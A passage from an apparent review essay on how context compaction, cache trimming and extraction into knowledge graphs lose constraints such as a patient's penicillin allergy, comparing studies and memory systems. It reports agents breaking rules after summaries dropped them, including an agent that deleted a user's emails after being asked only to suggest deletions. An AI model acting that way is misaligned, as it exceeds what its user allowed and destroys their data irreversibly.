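GLM's violation rate rose from 7% when it acted on its own summaries to 53% when it acted on DeepSeek's. The choice of agent also matters, because DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the summariser matters and the agent doesn't. A developer who tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper model for its summaries would need to test the agent again.

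Whether a model breaks the rules also depends on the harness. GLM kept to the rules in Chen's main test but broke them in 14 of 20 sessions when LangMem, a widely available memory library, handled the summaries. Cutting old messages can be worse than summarising them. In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, a setting that keeps only recent messages always removed the rule, and DeepSeek broke it every time. There were no violations when the oldest message was kept along with the newest ones, because the oldest message contained the rule.

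### Where the rule came from and what it forbids

How much compaction reduces compliance with a rule depends heavily on where the rule is in the prompt. Chen placed rules in four positions and measured how far violations rose after compaction. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry loaded into the conversation and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

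The figures for memory entries and tool outputs matter for the proposal to store facts outside the context window. Once a harness copies a stored allergy into the conversation, the next compaction may remove it like any other text. The stored copy remains, but the harness has to fetch it again.

Five of Chen's nine rules were company rules that a model could not guess, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction increased violations by 50 points for the company rules and 6 points for the safety norms. The English-only rule had the largest increase, at 67 points, while violations of the social security number rule did not increase.

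The difference makes sense because models learn general safety norms in training and can follow them without a reminder. It also means a standard safety test could miss the problem, since a model that refuses to leak personal data after compaction may still break company rules. A patient's allergy is like a company rule in this respect, because even a model trained to ask about allergies has to be told that John Doe is allergic to penicillin.

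### Better results on real tasks

Salle and colleagues report more reassuring results, at least for how well agents complete their work. They tested agents on three long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding software from a finished program and training small language models. They varied how often compaction happened by triggering it at different thresholds, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, but its scores barely changed. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 also barely changed across thresholds.

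GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was less robust to early compaction. It scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6's score on this kind of task stayed roughly the same, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The results cover only a few tasks of each kind and count only runs that produced a valid submission.

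Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agents saving their work in files. An agent that loses track of its progress can read its own code to find out where it was. But the software-rebuilding job also had three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. These rules were only in the first message, so the agent lost them after compaction unless the summary repeated them.

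Many summaries left out rules, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Across the three models, the average number missing rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Some of that rise may reflect the mix of models, because Opus 4.6 compacted less often and so contributed little to the later figures. Chen found a similar pattern under controlled conditions, with violations rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

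Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which people worked with an agent. They identified 269 constraints that users had stated, and the next summary kept 81% of them. A second, stricter judge put the figure at about 75%. These users lost far fewer constraints than Wang and colleagues' results would predict, but the losses were uneven:

- The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requests, which describe what the agent should build.
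- They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between stages.
- They dropped 36.8% of exclusions, such as not touching a particular file.

Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was a process instruction, and a ban on deletion is an exclusion. Summaries dropped instructions of these kinds about six times as often as feature requests.

The amount of harm the missing constraints did is less certain. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). In the software-rebuilding job, they broke a dropped rule after 0.6% of compactions and a preserved one after 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.6 mostly broke the rules before its first compaction, so compaction can't have been the main cause for that model.

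Chen found a much stronger effect because every session ended with a request that would break the rule. In real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Chen's 38% is therefore closer to the risk once a dangerous request arrives, while Salle and colleagues' figures also reflect how rarely such requests arrive. For a drug allergy, Chen's figure matters more, because a single request involving penicillin can kill the patient, even if most of the doctor's requests have nothing to do with it.

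### Why summaries keep the task and lose its limits

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects the information needed to continue the task. An agent sorting an inbox needs its goal and a record of its progress to continue. It can continue without the instruction to wait for approval, which matters only for doing the work correctly. Chen gives a similar explanation and adds that rules tend to be old by the time of compaction and have to share very little space with current work.

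The wording of the summary prompt is only part of the cause. With OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept far more constraints in agent sessions and research tasks than with Anthropic's, but fewer in the chats. Salle and colleagues also asked for constraints in their prompt, and GPT-5.3-Codex still left out all three rules in 80% of its summaries.

Repetition may also explain some of the pattern. An agent building a feature mentions it repeatedly in plans, code and test results, but may never mention a file it has to leave alone. The conversation would then contain many references to the feature and one to the exclusion. Wang and colleagues found that repetition improves retention, but Salle and colleagues did not compare how often users and agents had mentioned each kind of constraint.

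None of these three experiments tested whether a summary keeps a medical fact, but Doe's allergy has several features that went with high losses. The patient mentioned it only once, early on, and the doctor's later work didn't depend on it. It also came from a finished visit, so a summary focused on unfinished work would probably omit it.

### Trimming the model's cache

Software can also discard part of a conversation without summarising it. On a phone or laptop, it may delete parts of the model's key-value cache to save memory, using a rule called an eviction policy to choose which parts. The transcript stays the same, but the model can no longer use the deleted parts when it answers.

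Zhu and colleagues tested several such policies on their conversations about allergies and other personal facts. Each conversation had 30 rounds of everyday requests, such as reminders and shopping lists. The user mentioned one important fact in round 3 and another in round 16. The policies had to shrink the cache to 20% of its size before the question about these facts came at the end.

The policies worked on blocks of eight tokens, and a typical conversation had about 161 blocks. A 20% budget allowed 32 blocks, but about 25 of these were automatically reserved for the beginning and most recent part of the conversation, leaving only seven for the policy to choose. H2O, the policy that ranked the facts highest, scores each block by the total attention it has received so far. It ranked the blocks containing the facts between 16th and 59th, ahead of most of the conversation but too low to be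 among the seven chosen.

With H2O, recall rose from 0% at a 20% cache budget to 43% at 40%, 80% at 60% and 96.5% at 80%, but trimming saved little memory at the 80% budget. The conversations were only about 1,300 tokens long, so the facts were lost because the policies could keep only a small share of the cache. A model with a million-token window would also have lost them if its software had trimmed the cache as heavily.

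Earlier tests had made eviction look much safer because they included the final question in the text before trimming it, so a policy could keep the blocks that matched the question. Under this setup, Zhu and colleagues found that a policy called SnapKV achieved 83% recall, but this fell to 1% when they hid the question until after trimming. A real assistant also has to trim the conversation before the user asks the question. Zhu and colleagues tried having a model predict the question, but in a simpler test this recovered only 9% of the facts.

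Summarising has the same problem, because the model writing the summary doesn't know what the user will need later. But the two kinds of loss differ in how easily software can undo them. After trimming, a program that still has the transcript can run the whole conversation through the model again, which takes time and memory. After summarising, the program has to find the relevant passage in an archive, if it kept one, and put it back into the prompt.

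Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. In the simpler test, two other small models also lost nearly all the facts once the question was hidden. The policies tested need no extra training, and methods that learn to predict future questions might do better. The results apply mainly to assistants that run on a user's device and trim their memory as they go.

### Why the measured losses differ

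Wang and colleagues' 17% retention and the 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions are less contradictory than they look. About a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requests, which are part of the task and which Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded. Retention in those sessions was about 64% for process instructions and exclusions alone. The 17% also includes several small open models and two methods that kept almost nothing, so GPT-5.4-mini's average of about 50% is a fairer comparison.

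Much of the remaining variation comes from the choice of model. In the software-rebuilding job, all models had the same harness and summary prompt, but Opus 4.6's summaries kept about 83% of the rules on average, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Summary length also matters, mainly relative to the length of the conversation. When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Wang and colleagues' summaries were mostly longer than 300 words but kept fewer constraints because they covered far longer conversations. If Chen's conversations were all close to 5,900 tokens, a 300-word summary compressed them by a factor of roughly 12 to 16. Wang and colleagues' best result at a similar ratio, with 10,000-token conversations, was about 90%, close to Chen's 88%.

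Every commercial model in these experiments now has a newer version. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini to its GPT-6 models, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 4. Anthropic has released successors to Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The open models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also have successors, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.

A developer can't infer from a model's age or its scores on ordinary tasks that its summaries will still mention an allergy. In Salle and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 left out more than three times as many rules as Opus 4.6, though both models date from early 2026. Current models may well write better summaries, as the poor results of GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model in the comparison, suggest.

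## The proposal to store critical facts in a knowledge graph

Garner's proposal, R-Memory (short for "relational memory"), copies Doe's allergy into a database on the day he mentions it, so a record survives even if the conversation is later cut or summarized. The language model handles the reasoning but relies on the database for memory. The article works through Doe's case with sample code but reports no experiment, so its conclusion that R-Memory ensures safety "regardless of the conversation length or complexity" is a prediction.

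### From Doe's remark to the doctor's prompt

R-Memory begins with an extraction model, a small language model used only to extract important facts from text as triples. It converts "I am severely allergic to Penicillin" into (John Doe, HAS_ALLERGY_TO, penicillin). A triple has no slot for severity, so Garner attaches "Anaphylaxis" to the relation as an extra property.

The triple goes into a knowledge graph with a fixed schema, a list of permitted entity types and edge types that a developer writes in advance. The schema in the article includes patients, drugs and conditions, with edge types such as HAS_ALLERGY_TO and HAS_FAMILY_HISTORY. A fixed list prevents the extraction model from recording one patient's allergy under HAS_ALLERGY_TO and another's under REACTS_BADLY_TO, where a search for the usual label would miss it. However, the graph cannot store a fact that has no matching edge type.

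Two days later, the doctor asks for the standard first-line antibiotic. An intent classifier, which can be another small model, assigns this request an action type. A hand-written table then gives the edge types to look up for that action. Garner's sample table has two rows:

| Action type | Requests it covers | Edge types to look up |
|---|---|---|
| MED_ORDER | Prescribing, dispensing or recommending a treatment | HAS_ALLERGY_TO, IS_CONTRAINDICATED_WITH, DOSE_LIMIT |
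| DIAG_ORDER | Ordering a scan or another test | HAS_CONTRAST_ALLERGY, HAS_IMPLANTS, REQUIRES_PREP |

The doctor's request is a MED_ORDER. The sample query, written in Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, searches for this pattern:

```
(p:Patient {id: 'JD001'}) -[:HAS_ALLERGY_TO]-> (a:Drug)
```

It returns the name of every drug that an allergy relation connects to patient JD001. The harness then puts the warning "Patient John Doe is severely allergic to Penicillin (Anaphylaxis risk)" at the start of the prompt, before the doctor's request. With the allergy back in its context window, the model can choose a different drug.

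The sample query doesn't do everything the table requires. It covers one of the three edge types for MED_ORDER, and it returns only the drug's name, so the severity in the warning can't have come from it. A query that followed the table would look more like this:

```
MATCH (p:Patient {id: 'JD001'})
  -[r:HAS_ALLERGY_TO|IS_CONTRAINDICATED_WITH|DOSE_LIMIT]->(x)
RETURN type(r), x.name, r.severity
```

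That is easy to fix. A more serious gap is that Garner describes no component to match the name the doctor typed to JD001, the number in the query. In a clinic with two patients named John Doe, a wrong match would produce an exact answer about the wrong patient.

### The lookup as a rule

Stated formally, the lookup for an entity $e$ and an action type $a$ is

$$R(e, a) = \{(s, r, o) \in G : s = e \text{ and } r \in T(a)\}$$

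Here $G$ is the graph, and $T(a)$ is the set of edge types that the table lists for action $a$. The rule returns every triple whose subject is the entity and whose edge type is in $T(a)$. For Doe and MED_ORDER, it returns the penicillin triple.

This rule works the same no matter how long ago Doe spoke, how much text has been added since, or how closely his remark resembles the doctor's request. People can also check the table for gaps. A pharmacist could read the MED_ORDER row and notice that it leaves out pregnancy or kidney disease, whereas nobody can inspect a set of embeddings for a missing safety check.

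The rule misses relations that don't start at the patient. A dose limit usually belongs to a drug, and a contraindication often links two drugs, or a drug and a condition. Looking these up requires specifying the drug under consideration, but the harness runs the lookup before the model has suggested one.

The table also needs a policy for requests that don't match exactly one row. "Order a CT scan with contrast and give him something for the pain" needs two rows, but Garner's classifier assigns a single action type. A request that matches no row is riskier, because the harness might look up nothing and the doctor couldn't tell. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a similar system that handles unmatched requests better. It sorts engineers' questions into eight types, matches the names in them to entries in a graph and then runs fixed code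 for that type. If a question fits none of the eight, the assistant declines to answer instead of forcing it into the nearest type.

R-Memory classifies user requests, so it can miss dangerous actions that an AI agent takes unprompted. Summer Yue asked her agent only to suggest emails to delete, but it went on to delete them without a new request that a classifier could have labelled as dangerous. To protect Yue's inbox, the harness would have to run the lookup before each tool call. This might be easier than Doe's case, because a call to a delete function already has a name and needs no classifier.

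### Garner's objections to other remedies

Garner objects to larger context windows because they cost more, still run out eventually, and require four times the time and memory for twice the text. The windows are finite, but Garner overstates the extra time and memory they need. Doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, but these are only part of the model's work, and the key-value cache only doubles. Garner also wrongly assumes that a longer window requires a larger model, and omits the better objection that even an unlimited window starts empty in a new chat.

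Garner is right that a summary isn't guaranteed to keep the allergy, and when the missing fact could kill a patient, that is reason enough to keep a separate copy. The article's broader claim, that compression discards information and cannot preserve key details, is too strong. Summaries in Salle and colleagues' real programming sessions kept about 81% of the constraints that users had stated.

The objection to similarity retrieval is that it stores details in large blocks of text and may not fetch the right block if the detail is only weakly similar to the request. Doe's allergy and a question about strep are a plausible example, although Garner gives no measurements. The example is not clear-cut, because Doe's name appears in the request and presumably in his visit notes, so a search that also matched keywords could find the notes.

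The article never considers pinning, even though Doe's allergies would fit on one line of every prompt about him.

### MemGPT and memory that the model manages

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential system for keeping memory outside the context window. The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. When the window is about 70% full, MemGPT warns the model, which can then save important details to a database or to a small block of notes that stays in every prompt. When the window is full, MemGPT removes older messages, adds them to a running summary and keeps the originals in a searchable archive.

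Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier chats. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% correctly when it had only a summary of the chats and 93.4% with MemGPT. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the full conversations, which were only 60 messages each, and it scored 94.4%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an archive can recover what a summary loses, but not that an archive works better than keeping the full text.

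In MemGPT, the model controls what is saved and when to search. The test questions referred explicitly to earlier chats, which is a strong hint to search the archive, but a doctor's request for the standard antibiotic contains no such hint. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where a critical fact is in storage but the model has no indication that it exists. R-Memory is designed to avoid this problem by running the allergy lookup for every MED_ORDER, whether or not the model would have started one.

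MemGPT's successor, Letta, has moved further from this approach. Letta's *Our next phase* announces that agents will keep their memory in ordinary files and edit them with general computer commands instead of MemGPT's special memory tools. The company is also dropping its "tool rules", hard-coded limits on an agent's actions, to avoid holding back more capable models. That may suit a programming assistant, but in a clinic, a rule that forces an allergy check is useful because the model cannot skip it.

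### Zep and typed relations

Among commercial products, Zep is probably the closest to R-Memory. It uses an open-source graph engine called Graphiti, which keeps the original messages and, unlike Garner's graph, links each extracted fact to its source message. A doctor could trace "anaphylaxis" back to Doe's words and see that he had said only "severely allergic".

Graphiti can also record when the fact in each relation became true and when it stopped being true. If new information contradicts an old fact, a model marks the old one as expired but keeps it in the graph as a record.

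Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, tested the system on LongMemEval, a set of questions about conversations averaging 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 71.2% correctly with Zep and 60.2% with the full conversation, even though Zep supplied only about 1,600 tokens. But on questions about what the assistant had said, accuracy fell from 94.6% with the full conversation to 80.4% with Zep, possibly because the graph had not captured those details. The tests used models from 2024, and newer ones handle long prompts much better.

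In these tests, Zep ranked facts by relevance and returned the top 20, so it could still have left out an allergy. The current product can also filter by edge type. The sample code in Zep's *Customizing Graph Structure* defines a DIETARY_PREFERENCE relation with a yes-or-no field for allergies. Developers can write a template that lists the edge types to include in a prompt, much like a row of Garner's table. They would have to add the classifier that picks a template for each action.

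The sample template includes at most five dietary preferences, while R-Memory's rule returns every match. For someone with a long list of food restrictions, the template could leave out the one that matters, so a developer who wanted Garner's guarantee would have to raise the limit.

Graphiti also has a table, described in Zep's *Custom Entity and Edge Types*, that is easy to confuse with R-Memory's. It specifies which relations can connect which kinds of entity, such as employment between a person and a company, but not which facts matter for an action.

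A research system called *REAL* (2026) does connect stored facts to requests, but more loosely. It labels each fact with the kind of question it might help to answer, such as one about causes or changes over time, and ranks facts higher when their labels match the request. A wrong label lowers a fact's rank but doesn't exclude it, so the system tolerates mistakes better than R-Memory does. However, even a correctly labelled allergy might not reach the prompt.

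### Mem0's experience with a graph

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared a memory system with and without a graph. The plain version stores facts as short sentences. The graph version adds triples. A model produces these by identifying the entities in a message, then the relations between them. Both versions answered questions about ten long conversations from the LOCOMO test, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage judged correct.

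| Type of question | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from one message | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| Facts combined from several sessions | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| Dates and order of events | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| Open-domain | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| All questions | 66.9 | 68.4 |

The graph improved answers to questions about time but slightly hurt recall of single facts, such as Doe's allergy. It also worsened answers to questions that combine several facts, although graphs are supposed to be good at following connections. Giving the model the whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, was much slower but scored 72.9%, higher than memory with or without the graph.

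These results show that storing conversation as a graph doesn't automatically improve accuracy. They don't directly test R-Memory, because Chhikara and colleagues retrieved triples by similarity instead of looking them up by edge type.

Mem0's developers have since removed the graph from their open-source software. codepointer, in *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs*, dates the change to April 2026 and suggests that the graph's small improvement did not justify searches that took three times as long and used twice as many tokens. Mem0 reports that the new version raised its LOCOMO score from 71.4 to 91.6, but the redesign also changed extraction and search, so the gain is only weak evidence of the graph's effect.

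The company's paid service still has a feature called graph memory, but it works differently. According to Mem0's *Graph Memory*, the service connects memories that mention the same person, place or thing and ranks them higher when a request mentions it too. It doesn't label the relations, so a harness could search for memories about John Doe but could not request every HAS_ALLERGY_TO relation. This version therefore can't support R-Memory's lookup.

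### TokenMizer's record of a session

TokenMizer, Mishra's system for programming sessions, stores facts from the conversation in a graph with 14 entity types, including tasks, files, errors and decisions, and 7 edge types. When the conversation reaches 85% of a set token budget, TokenMizer replaces it with a text version of the graph of up to 600 tokens. By default, it extracts facts using fixed text patterns instead of a model, which takes little compute but can miss anything phrased unexpectedly.

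TokenMizer keeps decisions that the user has cancelled and presents them as warnings, so that the model doesn't return to a rejected plan. This is useful because a summary might mention a rejected option without making clear that the user had rejected it.

Mishra tested the system on three invented sessions. It recovered 85% of decisions, compared with 70% for a simple keyword search, and both recovered 75.6% of completed tasks. Mishra wrote the sessions, the correct answers and the extraction software, and warns that this could inflate the results. The experiment didn't measure whether a model worked better with the resulting text.

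None of TokenMizer's 14 entity types is for constraints. Yue's instruction to wait for approval is not a task, a file or a decision about the software, so the system might have dropped it or filed it under an unsuitable type. Any fixed schema, including R-Memory's, has this weakness because it protects only the kinds of fact its designer thought of.

This kind of storage doesn't require a graph. The harness by Jena and colleagues lets the model save facts as labelled entries, such as a preferred programming language, and inserts every entry from the current conversation into each prompt. It adds entries from earlier conversations only when the model looks them up, although its similarity search also covers the text of those conversations. If the doctor opened a new chat for Doe's second visit, the allergy would reach the prompt only if the model looked it up or the search ranked Doe's old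 remark high enough.

### Five premises

For R-Memory to keep Doe safe, five things have to happen:

1. The extraction model notices the allergy and writes a triple.
2. The triple has the right patient, relation and drug.
3. The graph still holds an accurate, up-to-date record when the doctor asks.
4. The harness looks up the allergy and puts it in the prompt.
5. The model heeds the warning.

Garner concentrates on the lookup and largely takes the rest for granted. The article asks the extraction model for "high-signal" facts but doesn't define the term. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) offers a better test: an item needs protection if removing it would let some action become unsafe. This test catches "the patient is allergic to X", which a search for words like "never" or "must" would miss because it isn't phrased as a rule. The system in that paper also protects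 any item its classifier is very unsure about.

The steps form a chain, so the chance that the allergy affects the prescription is the product of their success rates:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Each $p$ is the share of cases in which a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded. In a hypothetical chain where each of the five steps works 97% of the time, the whole chain works 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the time. In roughly one case in seven, the warning is missing, wrong or ignored. Perfecting a single step would raise the total only to 89%. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

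Real success rates probably differ widely between steps, and the overall rate can't exceed the lowest of them. If the extraction model captures only 60% of allergies, even a perfect lookup will miss the other 40%. For the lookup to succeed, the harness has to identify the patient, classify the request and have the right edge type in the table. If each of these also worked 97% of the time, the overall rate would drop to about 81%.

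A developer can't calculate the whole system's success rate by multiplying published figures for extraction, retrieval and compliance, because they come from different tests. Failures might also overlap, since a mumbled or ambiguous remark could cause trouble at several steps. If five steps, measured separately on the same kind of case, each succeeded 97% of the time, the success rate for the whole chain could be anywhere from 85% to 97%. The only reliable way to find the true rate is to test the whole system, from a patient's remark to a prescription.

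A failure at one step doesn't always cause harm. The allergy may still be in the conversation, the model's reply may include a question about allergies, or a pharmacist may catch the mistake. And 86% would be a great improvement on a summary that almost always dropped the allergy. But it would still be far from enough to ensure safety, especially if the doctor came to trust the system and stopped checking.

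### When the model suggests amoxicillin

Even if every part of R-Memory works, the model could still recommend a dangerous drug. Suppose the prompt warns that Doe is severely allergic to penicillin, so the model avoids penicillin and recommends amoxicillin, another standard treatment for strep. Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family, so it could also cause a life-threatening reaction.

The connection between amoxicillin and penicillin is a stored fact rather than reasoning, so by Garner's own principle that a language model shouldn't serve as a database, it belongs in the graph. A capable model will probably make this connection anyway, because medical texts mention it constantly. Storing such facts matters more for less familiar drugs and brand names, where a model's knowledge is less dependable.

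The developer could add triples such as (amoxicillin, BELONGS_TO, penicillins) and record Doe's allergy as one to the whole family. This alone wouldn't change the result, because the lookup returns only triples that start at Doe, and the new one starts at amoxicillin. The harness needs a rule that follows two relations. A drug $d$ is unsafe for a patient $e$ if

$$\exists c : (e, \text{HAS\_ALLERGY\_TO}, c) \in G \text{ and } \big(d = c \text{ or } (d, \text{BELONGS\_TO}, c) \in G\big)$$

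In words, the patient is allergic either to the drug itself or to a family that contains it. The harness could apply this rule before the model answers, by listing every penicillin in the warning, or afterwards, by checking the drug the model chose.

This is a better argument for a graph than Garner's original example, because a single patient's single allergy would fit just as well in an ordinary table with an allergy column. As codepointer points out, a graph takes more work to build, and the extra work is worthwhile only when software follows connections between facts or looks up their history.

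The extraction model can't supply the missing connection, since Doe never mentioned amoxicillin. It would have to come from a pharmacy reference that someone keeps up to date. Zep lets developers arrange entity types in a hierarchy, so a search for mammals also finds dogs. A search for penicillins could find amoxicillin in the same way. But a model assigns each entity its type by reading the developer's descriptions, so the link would still depend on a model's knowledge of drugs, though when the fact is stored rather than when the drug is prescribed.

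Some connections also hold only in some cases. A minority of people with a penicillin allergy react to cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, and the risk depends on the drug and on how severe the earlier reaction was. If the developer connects the two families, the harness will rule out drugs that Doe might safely take, but if the developer doesn't, the doctor will get no warning about the ones Doe should avoid.

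## What is lost when conversation is turned into graph facts

R-Memory can protect Doe only if a model first writes his allergy into the graph correctly. The model has to reword what he said, and a small change in wording can remove the part that matters. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives an example from programming. A user says early in a conversation, "Please use type hints everywhere." (Type hints are notes in code about what kind of data each part handles.) A summary records only that the user prefers "a consistent code style with type hints". Without the word "everywhere", a model could add type hints to only one file and still seem to have complied.

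In 50-turn conversations, An planted facts like this and asked about them later. Answers based on summaries contained the original wording 14% of the time, compared with 91% for answers based on verbatim chunks. A paraphrase that keeps the full meaning fails this test, so summaries preserve the meaning more often than 14% suggests.

Medical statements can lose details in the same way. The table shows three invented remarks and the triples a model might write using Garner's edge types.

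| What Doe says | Triple | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I might be allergic to penicillin. I got a rash once when I was five." | (John Doe, HAS_ALLERGY_TO, penicillin) | His doubt, the type of reaction and his age |
| "I can't take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin." | (John Doe, IS_CONTRAINDICATED_WITH, ibuprofen) | The condition |
| "No more than two grams of paracetamol a day, because of my liver." | (John Doe, DOSE_LIMIT, paracetamol) | The amount and the reason |

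The first triple could keep Doe from getting the best antibiotic because of a childhood rash that may have had another cause. The second would still rule out ibuprofen after he stopped taking warfarin, and the third omits the limit. A developer can add properties for certainty, conditions and amounts, as Garner does for severity. But the schema then needs a property for every detail that might matter, and the model has to fill each one in correctly.

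### The same conversations stored in two ways

To measure how much extraction loses, An built one question-answering system and changed only what it stored. One version stored conversations verbatim in chunks of 512 characters. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read 40 turns at a time and wrote short items of eight types, such as decisions, key facts and personal attributes, each with a supporting quotation. Both versions used the same search, which found 30 candidates and passed the best 15 to GPT-4o to answer the question. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

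The questions came from tests the developers of Mem0 and Zep used. LoCoMo has ten two-person conversations, averaging about 300 turns, each held over many dated sessions. One question is when a speaker called Caroline went to a support group. An's main comparison used 699 questions that involve dates, several pieces of evidence or general knowledge.

LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own chat history between a user and an assistant. Some are about a single detail, such as the subject of the user's degree. Others require the system to combine information from several sessions, keep track of changes, reason about dates or recognise that the history doesn't contain the answer. Language models generated the conversations in both tests and people checked them, so neither test shows how real patients talk.

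The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct.

| What the system stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| Verbatim chunks with a graph | 43.1 | Not reported |
| Extracted items with a graph | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Chunks and extracted items with a graph | 42.5 | 64.6 |

Replacing the text with extracted items lowered scores by 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 22 on LongMemEval-S. The graph linked related items so that the search could move from one to another, but it couldn't restore details that no item contained. Adding the graph didn't improve results with chunks, and in an earlier run it raised the score for extracted items only from 25.8% to 28.6%.

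The experiment tested the kind of extraction that R-Memory depends on. Like the Mem0 comparison, though, it didn't test lookup by edge type, because An's graph had no labelled relations.

An also checked several other explanations for the gap. Chunks are longer than extracted items, so GPT-4o received nearly twice as much text when given chunks. Letting it see up to 60 extracted items raised the LoCoMo score only to 29.2%. In another test, An stored the original text in sentence-sized pieces and concluded that their size explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap, with most of the rest coming from lost content.

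A stronger extractor didn't help much either. On three of the conversations, 30.3% of answers were correct when GPT-4o did the extraction, compared with 29.7% when GPT-4o-mini did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the extraction and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, both versions improved, but the gap widened to 20.7 points. Current frontier models might extract more carefully, but An did not test them.

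Questions about a single fact are the closest match to Doe's allergy. On LoCoMo's 841 questions of this kind, An reported scores of 82.6% for chunks and 49.3% for items from An's extractor. In a similar test, Mem0's own software scored 71.7%, against 82.9% for chunks. The size of the loss depends on the extractor, but even the smaller loss would be serious if the missing facts were allergies.

### Where the facts disappeared

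To find out whether extraction or search was at fault, An examined 58 questions that the system answered correctly from chunks but not from extracted items, and whose answers appeared within a single turn of the conversation. In 17 cases, no stored item contained the answer. In 23, the answer appeared only in a field that copied some surrounding text. In the other 18, the extracted text contained the answer, but the system still got the question wrong.

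This count relied on matching words, so An also had a model judge whether any extracted item stated the answer in other words. The model found such an item for only 2 of the 42 questions it could check reliably. Most of these failures therefore began with extraction, but the 58 questions don't represent the whole test because they are ones where extraction did badly.

The extractor often missed facts that speakers only implied. Its instructions included "John is single" as an example of a fact to record, but it didn't record that Caroline was single. It also missed feelings, casual references to dates and negative statements. It sometimes reversed statements such as "does NOT want X". Missing an allergy would leave the doctor without a warning, and a system that reversed the statement could list penicillin as safe.

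### Facts that fit the schema

Extraction did well when An planted facts that already matched one of the item types, each a single clear statement such as a decision or a reminder. Extracted items preserved the exact wording 93% of the time, slightly more often than chunks, because each item included a quotation. On questions that required combining several planted facts, the extraction system passed 81% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the best system that searched chunks.

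Doe's statement, "I am severely allergic to penicillin", is much like these planted facts. Other patients might say "Penicillin nearly killed me once" or mention a bad reaction without using the word "allergy". A dose limit is harder to fit into one triple because it includes an amount, a period of time, and often a condition.

But a medical extractor would have an advantage that An's lacked, because a clinic already knows that it will need to check allergies before every prescription. An points out that extraction, like summarising, requires deciding what matters before anyone has asked a question, which is a serious problem for an assistant that talks about anything. A medical model that looked only for allergies, current drugs and a few other kinds of fact might miss far fewer of them. Wang and colleagues built a similarly narrow extractor for constraints, but none of the experiments in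 this section tested one on medical conversations.

Extracted items also did better than chunks on 446 LoCoMo questions that the conversations don't answer. The system correctly declined to answer 15% of these when it used extracted items and 6.5% when it used chunks. According to An, the chunks may have given the model more related text from which to construct a wrong answer. Both rates are too low for a clinic, where a model may have to report that a patient's record doesn't mention allergies.

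### Adding structure to the text

The case for structured records is stronger when they supplement the conversation. In *GRAVITY*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write three kinds of record from the original dialogue: profiles of people and things, descriptions of events, and summaries of topics that came up in several sessions. They added the relevant records to prompts from five existing memory systems, including Zep and Mem0. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.4% on LongMemEval and from 59.3% to 66.8% on LoCoMo. The gains were about twice as large with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

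In one example resembling Doe's case, a speaker had mentioned his favourite dish from a cooking show only in passing, and the task was to name it. The memory system LightMem found other discussion of the show but missed the relevant turn. The profile in GRAVITY contained the answer, coconut milk ice cream. Extraction can therefore capture a passing remark that a search of the conversation would miss.

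Sun and colleagues used LoCoMo to test whether the new records could replace the memories that LightMem retrieved. LightMem's memories alone scored 80.9%, the records alone 80.3%, and the two together 85.5%. The records alone were almost as useful as the memories alone, but removing the memories from the combined version lowered the score by about five points. LightMem compresses conversations before storing them, so this experiment doesn't measure the value of a full transcript.

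The records also introduced mistakes. In a sample of 50 questions that the memory systems answered correctly until GRAVITY was added, Sun and colleagues found these causes:

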